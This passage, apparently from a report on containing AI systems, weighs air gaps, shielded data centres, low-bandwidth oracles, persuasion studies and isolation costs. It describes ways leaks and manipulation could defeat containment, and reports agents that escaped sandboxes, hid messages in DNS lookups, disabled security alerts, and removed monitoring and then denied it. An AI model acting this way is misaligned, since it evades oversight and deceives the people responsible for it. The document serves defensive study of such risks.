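These thresholds suited the secrets of the time, which were mostly text. At one bit per second, the rate considered acceptable, a channel would leak about three and a half pages a day. But it would leak a 4,096-bit encryption key in a little over an hour, so the limit was far too loose for keys. The same limit is far stricter than necessary for the weights of a large model.

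MIRI's proposal for shielding existing data centres would allow several thousand times more, with a limit of a few thousand bits per second. That is still too slow to secretly train a model across several groups of machines in the usual way, where they constantly exchange large updates, and close to useless for running a model across them. Setting the limit there rather than at zero makes the defences much cheaper.

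The design encloses each group of eight server racks in sheet metal. Cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angled bends. A jammer inside fills the enclosure with radio noise, which the metal keeps out of the rest of the building. A sensor beside the jammer can check for suspicious signals during brief pauses in the noise. It can also check continuously by subtracting the noise, because the inspectors know its pattern and the data centre's owner does not.

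The other routes need their own barriers. Sound travels well through an unbroken column of water, so the cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank. Soft mounts under the racks and air gaps between them stop vibrations. The inspectors' own equipment converts the light in the outgoing optical cables into an electrical signal and back, so no light from the owner's machines gets out. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anyone drills up from a tunnel.

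Power cables are the most difficult part. A filter has to let the mains current through, and commercial filters also let through a range of low frequencies. MIRI calculates that each cable could then carry 10,000 to 66,000 bits per second, so the 64 cables of one group could carry 640,000 to 4.3 million, which is hundreds of times the intended limit. According to the proposal, a device on each cable that adds noise and monitors for signals should reduce this to tens of bits per second per cable. Even at 30 bits per second each, 64 cables would use about 1,900 of the few thousand bits per second that the limit allows.

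The materials would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of racks, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the machines inside. Guards and inspections are not included and could cost far more. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden devices would damage or destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars. Those ten would have about a 65 per cent chance of including an altered rack if one in ten had been altered, but less than a 10 per cent chance if one in a hundred had been.

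There are good reasons to treat the estimate with caution. The author describes it as the result of three weeks' research, nobody has built a prototype, and the price of power filters is uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them to order. According to the survey, possible parties to an agreement would first want to build a prototype and attack it.

Protecting a laboratory's weights also differs from checking a treaty. The owner in MIRI's scenario loses if inspectors catch it cheating even once, so it has to avoid any real chance of detection. A thief who wants an encryption key may not mind being caught a minute after getting it. But the laboratory owns the building and the machines, so it can search them at any time without negotiating.

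As with parallel links, the leaks from separate groups of racks add up. A cluster of 200,000 chips would fill about 350 groups of the size in MIRI's example. If each leaked 5,000 bits per second, an intruder who controlled them all could send out 1.75 million bits per second, enough to copy a trillion-parameter model in about 53 days. The intruder would need receivers close enough to pick up every group, or a way to combine the signals on something that leaves the building, such as the power supply.

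Shielding is a better use of money when the permitted link is small. If a public service's answers could hide 40 million bits per second, a leak of 5,000 bits per second through the walls would add almost nothing, and the money would be better spent on checking the answers. If the permitted link carried only 1,000 bits per second, the same leak would be five times the link's capacity.

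## How a short message can do harm

Bandwidth limits and shielding restrict how many bits leave an isolated system, but not what happens when somebody acts on them. A bit count measures only how many different messages the sender could have chosen from, so a harmless message and a disastrous one of the same length have the same count.

### A one-word answer and a short program

Suppose the operators of a chemical plant ask an isolated AI system whether a pressure reading means they should shut the plant down. The answer is yes or no, which is one bit. If the system wrongly answers no and the operators trust it, the plant may explode. The harm one bit can do depends on how the operators use it. If they also check the pressure with separate instruments, a wrong answer may do no harm.

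Suppose staff ask the system for a program that converts files from one format to another. Forty lines of code hold about 1,600 characters, or 12,800 bits, which cross a link of 1,000 bits per second in about 13 seconds. Staff carry the program to an office computer and run it. The program can then do anything that computer allows, and if the computer is on the internet, it can download a much larger program or give an outsider a way in. The operators have thought about both outcomes that the answer about the plant can lead to, but nobody has a list of everything the program might do.

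Both harms can be done with few bits, so the argument for slow links does not apply to them. The program can also open another connection across the air gap if staff run it on a machine connected to the isolated cluster.

An answer can also change the thing it describes. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) calls this performativity and treats it as a basic problem for any AI oracle, meaning a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, simulated it with 26 fictional companies. Once a forecast was published, a company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle forecast 6, and exactly 10.5 if it forecast 10.5. Training that rewarded accurate public forecasts would therefore push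 the oracle towards forecasting 10.5, and its record would look perfect even though its forecast had raised the profit by three quarters.

### An oracle with a fixed list of answers

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) found considerable challenges in controlling an oracle, even though such a system only answers questions. The strictest response is the low-bandwidth oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed five years later. It limits the number of bits in each answer, whereas a slow link limits the number per second.

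One proposal for containing an oracle, an AI that answers questions, is deliberately based on worst-case assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets a higher reward for escaping than for anything else, and at least one of its possible outputs would lead people to release it. Its isolation is otherwise perfect. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will write whatever gets it out. The designers therefore restrict it to a list of answers that excludes any that might lead to its release. If they want to allow general messages, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

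Specifying one of 1,024 options takes 10 bits, while a page of text takes 24,000. Ten bits can still be valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 compounds, one of which blocks an infection. Testing them in random order would take about 512 tests on average. An oracle that identifies the right one cuts this to a single test, which also shows whether the oracle was correct.

The list rules out recipes, programs and arguments for release, but the system can still make a harmful choice among the permitted answers. "Keep the plant running" has to be on the plant operators' list, or the question would be pointless. Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument is about escape. In their model, an oracle that cannot escape earns the most by answering correctly, but this holds only if the system pursues nothing but reward. A model that had acquired some other aim in training could pick the worst of the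 1,024 options, which takes the same 10 bits as picking the best. The designers can limit the damage by leaving out any option whose consequences they couldn't accept.

Many safe answers can also add up to a dangerous one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine that designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, which allow 32 options, but need to answer a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If nobody can check the first half until both have arrived, the two oracles can each supply part of a dangerous message. A single oracle that earns reward across several questions can do the same, so the reward for each answer must depend on that answer alone. Over 100 questions with 1,024 options each, an oracle sends 1,000 bits. That is enough for 125 characters of text, which could contain a short command, although somebody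 outside would have to know how to decode it.

The remedy is to break a question into parts and check each answer before asking the next. For the compounds, staff could ask which group of 32 contains the right one, test a mixture of that group, and only then ask which of the 32 it is. This works only when somebody can check the answer to each part separately, and many questions can't be split that way.

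Armstrong and O'Rourke also recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear the oracle's reply. A forecast of which share will rise most fails this test if investors buy the share because of the forecast. Some questions with no obvious correct answer can still qualify. For example, a funder who wants to know which of many research projects is most promising could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

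Another design, the counterfactual oracle, relies on its reward for safety and places no limit on the length of answers. Operators normally switch the oracle off before anyone reads its answer, and it receives no reward. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system sets the reward by comparing the answer with what happens. The oracle therefore gains nothing by manipulating its readers. In the simulation with the 26 companies, its error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because publication changed the profits. The design needs questions that a machine can score and a scoring system that the oracle can't tamper with.

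### The AI-box role-plays

Most people who use an AI system want it to write sentences, which also lets it make arguments. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tried to show that a very intelligent system could persuade a person to release it from confinement using only a text chat. In his role-play, one person acts as the confined AI and the other as a gatekeeper who can release it, and they talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky played the AI and agreed to pay the gatekeeper $10 in one game and $20 in another for not releasing him, but both gatekeepers released him.

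Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* describes three more games, which he played after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost the next two and stopped. With his two earlier wins, he won three games out of five, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Neither player may reveal what happened without the other's consent, and Yudkowsky never published the transcripts, so outsiders cannot check which arguments worked. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

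The rules also differ from laboratory conditions. The gatekeeper must decide alone, without consulting friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the player acting as the AI can declare that the week has passed, and that player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper wants to run. A commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by someone who lost as the AI, said they would respond to a real system by thinking overnight and asking other people.

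Some of the role-play's rules favour the gatekeeper. Accepting a blueprint for a dangerous machine, or granting a limited internet connection that a real AI could exploit, does not count as a release. The role-play therefore leaves out the case of the short program, where staff can do harm without deciding to release the system. Yudkowsky's rules also let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without considering it. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported two wins as the AI and wrote new rules that forbid such replies.

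*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* questions the results by comparing the gatekeeper to a prison guard. Guards seldom let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than they are. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that an AI system could get itself released by asking. But unlike a guard, who doesn't need the prisoner's advice, a laboratory runs its AI system in order to act on what it writes.

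### Experiments on persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with either a person or a leading AI model, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or a model. Half of the chats lasted 14 minutes or longer. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

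The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved it.

| Human persuaders | Shift caused by the humans (points) | Additional shift caused by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
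| 43 of those debaters after further coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The humans had good reason to try hard, as the best performers in all but the first group won up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research. For their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average.

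In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group's, and a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

Speed and length accounted for most of the AI's lead. The models wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all groups, those who made more such claims persuaded more. The claims did not need to be true, since participants were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

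In the slowed condition, the AI sent 55 words every 92 seconds, or about 29 bits per second. A link of 1,000 bits per second would deliver a 294-word message in 14 seconds, so it would probably preserve much of the AI's advantage. A link of 70 bits per second, matched to what one person can read in a day, would take more than three minutes. But even a link slow enough to remove the advantage would leave the AI as persuasive as the coached debaters. The slowed AI wrote about 350 words over a whole conversation, less than one page.

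Earlier research was less clear. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled previous studies and found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, though results varied greatly between studies. The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and tested them against stronger opponents.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading does little to make isolation safer, because a staff member has to stay persuaded for only a few minutes to run a harmful program.

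### What carries over to trained staff

The participants were paid volunteers discussing politics with strangers. Shifting an opinion by 14 points is very different from getting an employee to break a security rule. The AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Laboratory staff know that the text comes from a machine that may be hostile, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

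Training can probably help people resist persuasion by an AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 274 participants a short interactive lesson in which they acted as a language model going through training, while the others watched a video on the history of AI. Participants then faced an AI that asked for a donation, tried to get money out of them or recommended a hotel. The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of an untrained group gave in, about 37 per cent of a trained group would. The true reduction in the odds could be as small as 4 per cent. The test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how long the protection lasts.

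Staff may also come to trust a system that has served them well. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser before giving a final answer. Some AI advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

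Feedback does not protect against a system that answers honestly until a lie would matter. In one of the experiments, AI advisers that had answered the first four questions correctly persuaded participants of false answers to the fifth. A laboratory might consult its system thousands of times before asking about something dangerous, and by then its good record would give staff a reason to check its answers less.

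### Readers, formats and checks

A laboratory can require several readers to approve each answer. Suppose a message has a one in ten chance of persuading any one reader. If three readers judge independently, it has a one in a thousand chance of persuading all three. But they read the same text and have probably had the same training, so an argument that works on one is more likely to work on the others. The true chance is somewhere between one in a thousand and one in ten.

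More readers increase the risk if any of them can act alone. If each of the three has the same one in ten chance of being persuaded, the message has a 27 per cent chance of persuading at least one, which is enough if that person can take a program to another computer and run it. The rule therefore has to cover what people can physically do as well as what they are allowed to do. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee whose members could each release the AI but were allowed to do so only together. He left others to run the test. Encouragingly, the open-source maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise refused an agent's malicious code.

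A manipulative message that works one time in a thousand has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 700 tries. Readers who notice an attempt at manipulation should stop the work and have the attempt investigated, because if they only reject the message, the system can try again.

Questioning the system is a poor way to check it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 consultants who used the older model GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants challenged its answers, GPT-4 defended them with more statistics, then apologies and flattery, and finally a wider range of appeals. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticise the answers. A second model offers another opinion, but an attacker can also write text to mislead it.

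A gateway that passes only a number or one of a few listed options leaves less room for argument. The UK AI Security Institute found that persuasion was strongest in long conversations full of information, which such a gateway rules out. Jones and colleagues found that a bare hint such as "the correct answer is A" persuaded people substantially less than a conversation did. But people were no better at resisting false hints than true ones, so a short format doesn't help the reader judge whether an answer is right. It also removes the explanation that a specialist could have examined.

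Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone given two supposed factors of a thousand-digit number can multiply them on an ordinary computer and need not trust the source. Staff can also test a proposed compound, though the test takes longer and may miss a side effect. There may be no practical way to check advice about a rare event, such as whether a new design will survive an earthquake, and people should give such advice little weight if it comes from a system they are trying to contain.

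Programs need the most care, because a program can pass every test and do harm only on a certain date or when it finds real customer data. Staff should be able to read the source code, so short, plain programs are better than long or compressed ones. They can then run the program on a separate machine with only the files it needs and no network connection, and they should keep these limits in place after testing. This extends Lampson's rule that anything a confined program calls must be confined too, since a program written by the isolated system deserves no more trust than the system itself.

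Operators can also choose in advance which mistakes an answer can cause. At the chemical plant, they could let the system's "yes" trigger a shutdown but never let its "no" override the instruments. A wrong "no" then leaves them no worse off than without the system, provided they watch the instruments as closely as before. They lose some production if a "yes" is wrong, and they can stop consulting the system if this happens too often.

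## What isolation costs in research, testing and use

The argument for a slow link assumes that it can carry the data useful work requires. Whether it can depends mostly on where the work takes place, because a limit at the boundary does not slow traffic inside the cluster. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, and for a model with a trillion parameters, one full update can be as large as the weights. Updates travel inside the cluster over the laboratory's own fast cables, but sending one that large over a 5 kbit/s link would take 51 years.

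A laboratory can train a model at full speed behind a slow link, provided all the chips are on the same side of it. Isolation makes it harder to bring in software and data, send out results, and let staff and customers work from somewhere else, as many of them want to.

### Fast in, slow out

A research team that needs 50 gigabytes of software and data from outside would wait about two and a half years for it to arrive at 5 kbit/s. That is too slow for practical work, so designs such as the reference design described earlier let data in quickly over a one-way link and out slowly over a separate line. Over a 10 Gbit/s inbound link, the same 50 gigabytes arrives in 40 seconds.

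The outgoing line is still slow, and the table shows what that means for things a laboratory might want to send out.

| What has to leave | Size in bits | At 5 kbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of results | 24,000 | 5 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| A chart saved as a 100-kilobyte image | 800,000 | Under 3 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| A training set of a billion tokens written by the model | 17 billion | 39 days | Under 5 hours |
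| A 10-gigabyte log file | 80 billion | 6 months | 22 hours |
| A finished model with a trillion parameters | 8 trillion | 51 years | 93 days |

A low-bandwidth link can easily carry one person's text, but less easily that of a large organisation. If 2,000 researchers share a 5 kbit/s line that runs day and night, each can send out nine pages a day. One chart uses as much capacity as 33 pages, or more than three days of a researcher's share.

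Reading the pages takes more work than sending them. If each of the 2,000 researchers sends out three pages a day, the 6,000 pages would use only a third of the line's capacity, but at 240 pages per reader per day, checking them would take 25 full-time readers. That is one reader for every 80 researchers, and more if the pages contain code or figures that take longer to check.

These numbers work only if most research stays inside the boundary. Researchers with computers there can look at charts, search log files and compare models without using the line. The design then works well for a laboratory that mainly produces papers, decisions and short answers.

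A slow line works badly for a laboratory that sells access to its best model, because the finished model is the largest thing that has to leave. Staff would have to carry it out on disks, a route a thief could also use, and install it in data centres with fast connections to the public. From then on, the slow line protects only the copy in the research cluster, not the copies in those data centres. It can still protect a commercial model's weights between training and release, and the weights of models that the laboratory never sells.

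Letting data in quickly also gives up control over what reaches the model. Staff cannot read 50 gigabytes, and the material may contain instructions from an accomplice or examples that plant a hidden flaw. An outsider could send the model very long messages, and the model could reply with 750 pages an hour even if its outbound line ran at only 5 kbit/s. A slow line in both directions would limit this, but the laboratory could then bring in almost nothing useful.

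### Packages, patches and workarounds

Software for training models depends on many packages that other people write and keep changing. On a connected computer, a researcher can install a package and any others it needs with one command. Behind an air gap, someone has to check each package and bring it in.

If checking each imported package takes a day, a researcher who requests one may learn the next day that it needs a second, and the day after that the second needs a third. Importing all three takes three days instead of a minute, although each file would cross a fast inward link almost at once. Staff could avoid this by importing a whole collection of packages in advance. A 20-terabyte collection would arrive in about four and a half hours, but nobody can check that much by hand, so the laboratory would have to rely on automated screening, which a skilled attacker may be able to fool.

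Isolation also delays security patches. If staff import updates once a month, a patch waits about two weeks on average, plus the time needed to check it. Operators of isolated networks often accept this delay because outside attackers cannot reach the unpatched machines. That reasoning is much weaker when the possible attacker is an AI system already running on them. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that OpenAI's agents combined several unknown flaws to escape from a small virtual machine during the company's tests. One flaw was in Kata Containers, a widely used isolation program, and its developers have since fixed it. If a laboratory using the program installs the fix late, its own models could exploit a publicly known flaw to escape.

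Stored web pages can make delays in patching more dangerous. If a laboratory updates its copy of the web every week but its software every month, a model may read about a flaw before staff have fixed it. Staff can avoid this by importing patches before they refresh the pages, or by holding back recent security news. Checking patches less carefully to save time would be risky, because a patch can carry an attack if someone has tampered with the supplier.

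People work around delays. If the official review takes two days, an employee with a deadline may photograph the page in a few seconds instead. Someone may also connect a computer to a phone's network for a quick download, or put a confidential question to a public chatbot at home because the approved model inside gives worse answers. The employee usually means no harm, but each of these workarounds opens a route that the designers did not account for.

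To discourage staff from bypassing the transfer rules, labs can search people, ban devices, and make the official route quicker than the unofficial one. If reviewers clear a one-page request in ten minutes, staff have little reason to photograph the screen instead. Reviewing that quickly costs more because it takes more reviewers, and they miss more because they are hurried. Nobody has published figures on how often AI researchers evade such rules.

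Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes security measures OpenAI used before the 2026 breakouts and how staff reacted to them. OpenAI kept its most sensitive technology on computers that never connect to the internet, and blocked outside connections unless they were explicitly approved. It also limited which employees could know about certain projects, and some staff found these limits almost impossible to work with. One person told the *Financial Times* that "you either had everything or nothing". OpenAI has since refined the approach. The complaint seems to be mainly about who could discuss what, so it is better evidence of the problems with all-or-nothing access than of the difficulty of working without a network.

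### Where the researchers sit

The need for staff to work on site is the hardest drawback to remove through engineering. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an air gap would put research teams inside the data centres, and gave Iowa as an example location. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) reports that he told *Fortune* in October 2026 that this would be a huge overhead. He was not sure the security benefits would justify it for a company that adopted an air gap alone.

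This is an informed opinion, and Adler gave no figures for either side of the comparison. The condition that the company acts alone matters a good deal, because a laboratory that isolates itself while its rivals don't may fall behind them. If all the leading laboratories had to work the same way, each would still bear the burden of the move, but none would fall behind the others because of it.

A slow line still makes working from home difficult. An ordinary screen has about two million pixels, and sending their colours uncompressed takes about 50 million bits, or nearly three hours at 5 kbit/s. Compressing the picture to a tenth of that size still takes more than a quarter of an hour per screen. A screen of plain text, with 24 lines of 80 characters, takes three seconds. A researcher could type commands and read short replies this way, as people did on terminals decades ago, but only while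 few colleagues were using the line.

Adler's objection holds in full only if the air gap surrounds a single building. The SL5 draft allows the isolated network to include remote offices, so research teams could stay in San Francisco or London, though they would have to leave their phones outside and could not log in from home. The laboratory would have to pay for the offices, and it may lose people who would rather work elsewhere.

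An OpenAI security engineer, tired of readers asking why OpenAI couldn't just disconnect its models from the internet, answered in an anonymous post on X in September. He wrote that training runs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test the environments in which models train. An environment is a task together with the programs the model may use and a way of scoring the result. UNN reports that OpenAI had previously confirmed the engineer's role.

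The difficulty he describes makes isolation laborious but not impossible. If 2,000 people each change one environment a week, the security team has 2,000 changes to check, and any of them may add a service with its own route to the internet. A laboratory can make this easier by building environments from a small set of approved parts, but researchers would then have to wait for a new part whenever the existing ones did not cover an idea.

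About a month after the post, OpenAI announced that its frontier models were training without live internet access. According to Clubic, its researchers still run their experiments remotely, and only the models are confined to a stored copy of the web. This avoids most of the drawbacks Adler described, but OpenAI has to keep the staff connections, and an agent might attack any of them.

### What the change cost OpenAI

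OpenAI has published more about the cost of tightening isolation than any other laboratory, although it gives times and proportions rather than sums of money. In its post of 18 August 2026, it wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The table lists the interruptions that OpenAI and Clubic describe.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | For how long |
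|---|---|---|
| After the July breakout | Frontier models in research clusters, where a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | A limited route for running code returned "fairly quickly"; OpenAI then cleared the workloads one by one |
| Summer | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
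| Summer | Many workloads that did not yet meet the new standard | Until OpenAI had moved each one to a stricter environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training of the most advanced models | 11 days |

The two pauses with known lengths total about 25 days in less than three months. Not all of that time should be attributed to isolation. OpenAI stopped work because its existing isolation had failed, and it rebuilt the system in a hurry while expensive chips and researchers were held up. A laboratory that had built a closed environment before it needed one might have avoided the pauses, though it would have paid for the engineering earlier. The August pause also gave OpenAI time to extend its monitoring.

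Safety research was also delayed. OpenAI limited the delay by moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first, but this work also requires running capable models with tools. An isolation rule imposed overnight can stop the experiments meant to show whether a model is safe.

Some costs continue after the move. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the model activity it covers, though this varies considerably between workloads. At that rate, running models on 10,000 chips would require about 2,000 more for monitoring. The company also reserves what it calls substantial compute for agents that keep attacking its own defences, according to ETV Bharat. Clubic reports that the attacks during the September pause used hundreds of billions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, which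 is probably small next to the cost of training a frontier model. OpenAI now requires a similar round of attacks before each frontier training run, so the delay may cost more than the tokens.

A laboratory might in principle replace some isolation with close monitoring and keep its connections. Two incidents at OpenAI in early October count against relying on this. In one, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the security team. In the other, an agent running GPT-6 Astra removed its monitoring module and then denied it. Clubic quotes OpenAI as explaining that both agents took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. Clubic interprets the move offline as a half-admission that OpenAI notices its agents' misbehaviour too slowly.

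OpenAI's customers also wait longer for new models. In November the company wrote that its new requirements slow releases and that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The requirements include evidence of good behaviour during training and a written safety case, so the delay cannot be attributed to isolation alone.

### Training on stored pages

It is unknown whether stored pages train models as well as the live internet does. UNN and the Greek technology site Infocom both note the uncertainty, and OpenAI has not published a comparison.

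A stored copy of web pages is probably good enough for learning to find and read documents, since most pages look the same offline. It is less suitable for tasks in which the website responds. A model learning to book a flight has to fill in forms, handle error messages and cope when a seat sells out halfway through. The laboratory can build an imitation airline site, but building it and keeping it up to date takes work. The model may also learn the imitation's quirks, such as a form that accepts impossible dates, and then fail on a real site.

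OpenAI offers business customers an offline search mode for ChatGPT, which shows what users lose when a model works from stored pages. The mode uses only pages in OpenAI's own index or stored copies. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT* warns that pages may be missing, incomplete or older than the live version. Search Engine Roundtable, a site about web search, adds that a user who asks for a particular address will get the page only if OpenAI has stored it, and that the results may not show when OpenAI stored it. A user checking today's share price or a newly changed law may therefore not notice that the answer is out of date.

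The mode exists because a request for a live page is also an outgoing message. The address can contain a password or a customer's name, and whoever runs the site receives it. Clubic reports that the model in OpenAI's September breakout also used requests to send messages, hiding its questions inside the domain names it asked to look up. Using stored pages removes this route, but Search Engine Roundtable notes that the pages can still contain false information and malicious instructions.

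OpenAI has not said how long it will accept these limits. According to Engadget, the company will train without internet access until improved safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not described those improvements. Researchers therefore can't plan around an end date, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has met its condition.

### The debate over live tests

Isolation conflicts more sharply with testing, because a test is meant to predict what a model will do outside the test environment. For a generation, technology companies have run dangerous software in sealed sandboxes so that it could not harm anyone else. After the breakouts of summer 2026, some security specialists proposed connecting the sandboxes used for AI models to the internet. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes this debate.

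Dan Lahav, chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argues that the industry has an obligation to find out what AI models can do. He says measuring their abilities requires getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". He and others suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Irregular's configuration errors had let models reach the internet, and the company now says it is working with others on new standards. Irregular sells tests, so it has a commercial interest in how the industry runs them, but Lahav's argument doesn't depend on that interest.

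Tests on a closed network can underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. An agent may fail an exercise because it lacks a tool it could have downloaded from the internet in seconds. The network may also be easier to attack than a real one, because exercise designers usually plant a flaw that an attacker can find, and there may be no staff to notice strange traffic and block it.

It is also hard to learn from a closed test whether a model would hold back when real people could get hurt. If it attacks, it may have believed the targets weren't real, so it might not attack a real hospital. If it holds back, it may have guessed that the testers were watching. Malware writers have long made programs that stay quiet when they detect a sandbox, and a capable model might do something similar without being programmed to.

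Live access in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise revealed the pressure on a real maintainer and his refusal, which a closed test would not have shown. But ten runs, about 8 per cent of the total, included unsanctioned actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.5 per cent. If the 8 per cent rate applied elsewhere, a laboratory that made only 20 live runs would have about an 80 per cent chance of at least one incident. Clearer instructions might lower the rate, though it is unknown by how much.

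Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late to keep models off the internet because they are already being tested there, deliberately or not, and the damage is done. His claim about testing is largely true of 2026, but more access could still do further damage, since each new run can reach someone the earlier ones did not. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, points out that there may be victims nobody knows about, in which case the known incidents understate the harm from live testing.

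Even fast monitoring helps only with attacks that take longer than the response. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. Its teams then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. However, an agent can post a malicious file or send a message in seconds. Testers who allow live access therefore need barriers that block most harmful actions before they happen, such as a gateway that permits connections only to approved targets.

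Organisations could also volunteer as targets, as companies do when they hire people to break into their systems. The agent would then face real software and real defenders, and the gateway would block everything else. This seems a better compromise than open access for most measurements of hacking ability. However, volunteers are probably better defended than the average victim, and researchers couldn't see what the agent would do to people who hadn't consented.

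Testers could reserve fully open internet access for the few questions that need it, and use it only after the model has gone through closed tests. OpenAI calls live access unnecessary for "most evaluation", which leaves room for such cases. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations when it restricted internet access, which avoids the risk but removes a way to compare its models with other companies'.

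### Products that work in isolation

OpenAI argued in its older post on secure infrastructure that society gets nearly all the benefit of a model's weights from using them online. It was thinking of tools such as ChatGPT, whose users must be able to send requests to the machines that hold the weights. The argument is much weaker for customers whose users, documents and computers are all in one place.

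| Product | What has to cross the boundary | Effect of isolation |
|---|---|---|
| A model inside a hospital that summarises patient records | Updates coming in | Small, if staff keep its medical references current |
| A coding assistant on a classified network | Software packages and updates coming in | Moderate, because new packages arrive late |
| A research assistant that searches stored pages | Fresh copies of pages coming in | Answers may be out of date |
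| A public chat service | Every question and answer | Impossible with an air gap; needs a fast link |
| An agent that books travel or sends email | Every action it takes | Removes the purpose of the product |

A hospital could use a text model at another site that sends its answers over a 5 kbit/s line. Suppose 500 staff each ask 20 questions a day and receive 500-token answers. That is 5 million tokens a day, or at most 85 million bits. Spread over eight working hours, the answers would need about 3 kbit/s. One answer takes less than two seconds to send, although ten people asking at once would wait up to 17 seconds. Patient records and scans would travel to the model over the fast inbound link. A one-megabyte picture coming back would take 27 minutes, so the arrangement suits little besides text output.

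The example shows that the fourth premise can hold for a few hundred people and fail completely for a public service that handles a trillion tokens a day. It also makes it easy to miss that an air gap around the hospital protects the patients' data, while a slow link to the developer's cluster protects the developer's model weights.

If the developer installs the model inside the hospital, the hospital's technicians have the weights. A developer with 100 such customers has 100 more buildings from which someone could steal the weights, most of them less secure than its own. Encrypting the weights and running them only on locked hardware makes theft harder, but the customer still has the machine. The risk of theft is a serious objection to installing a developer's most capable model this way. It matters little for models whose weights are already public, so they are an easy choice for isolated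 networks.

The developer also can't see how customers use an isolated model, so it can't block abusive users, notice new ways of getting round the model's refusals, or learn that an answer has misled people. OpenAI (2026) says it kept such controls in its agreement with the US defence department. The models run only in the cloud, on remote computers that users reach over a network. OpenAI runs the software that checks their use, and staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI presents this as protection against misuse, but it also means the department depends on OpenAI to keep the service running.

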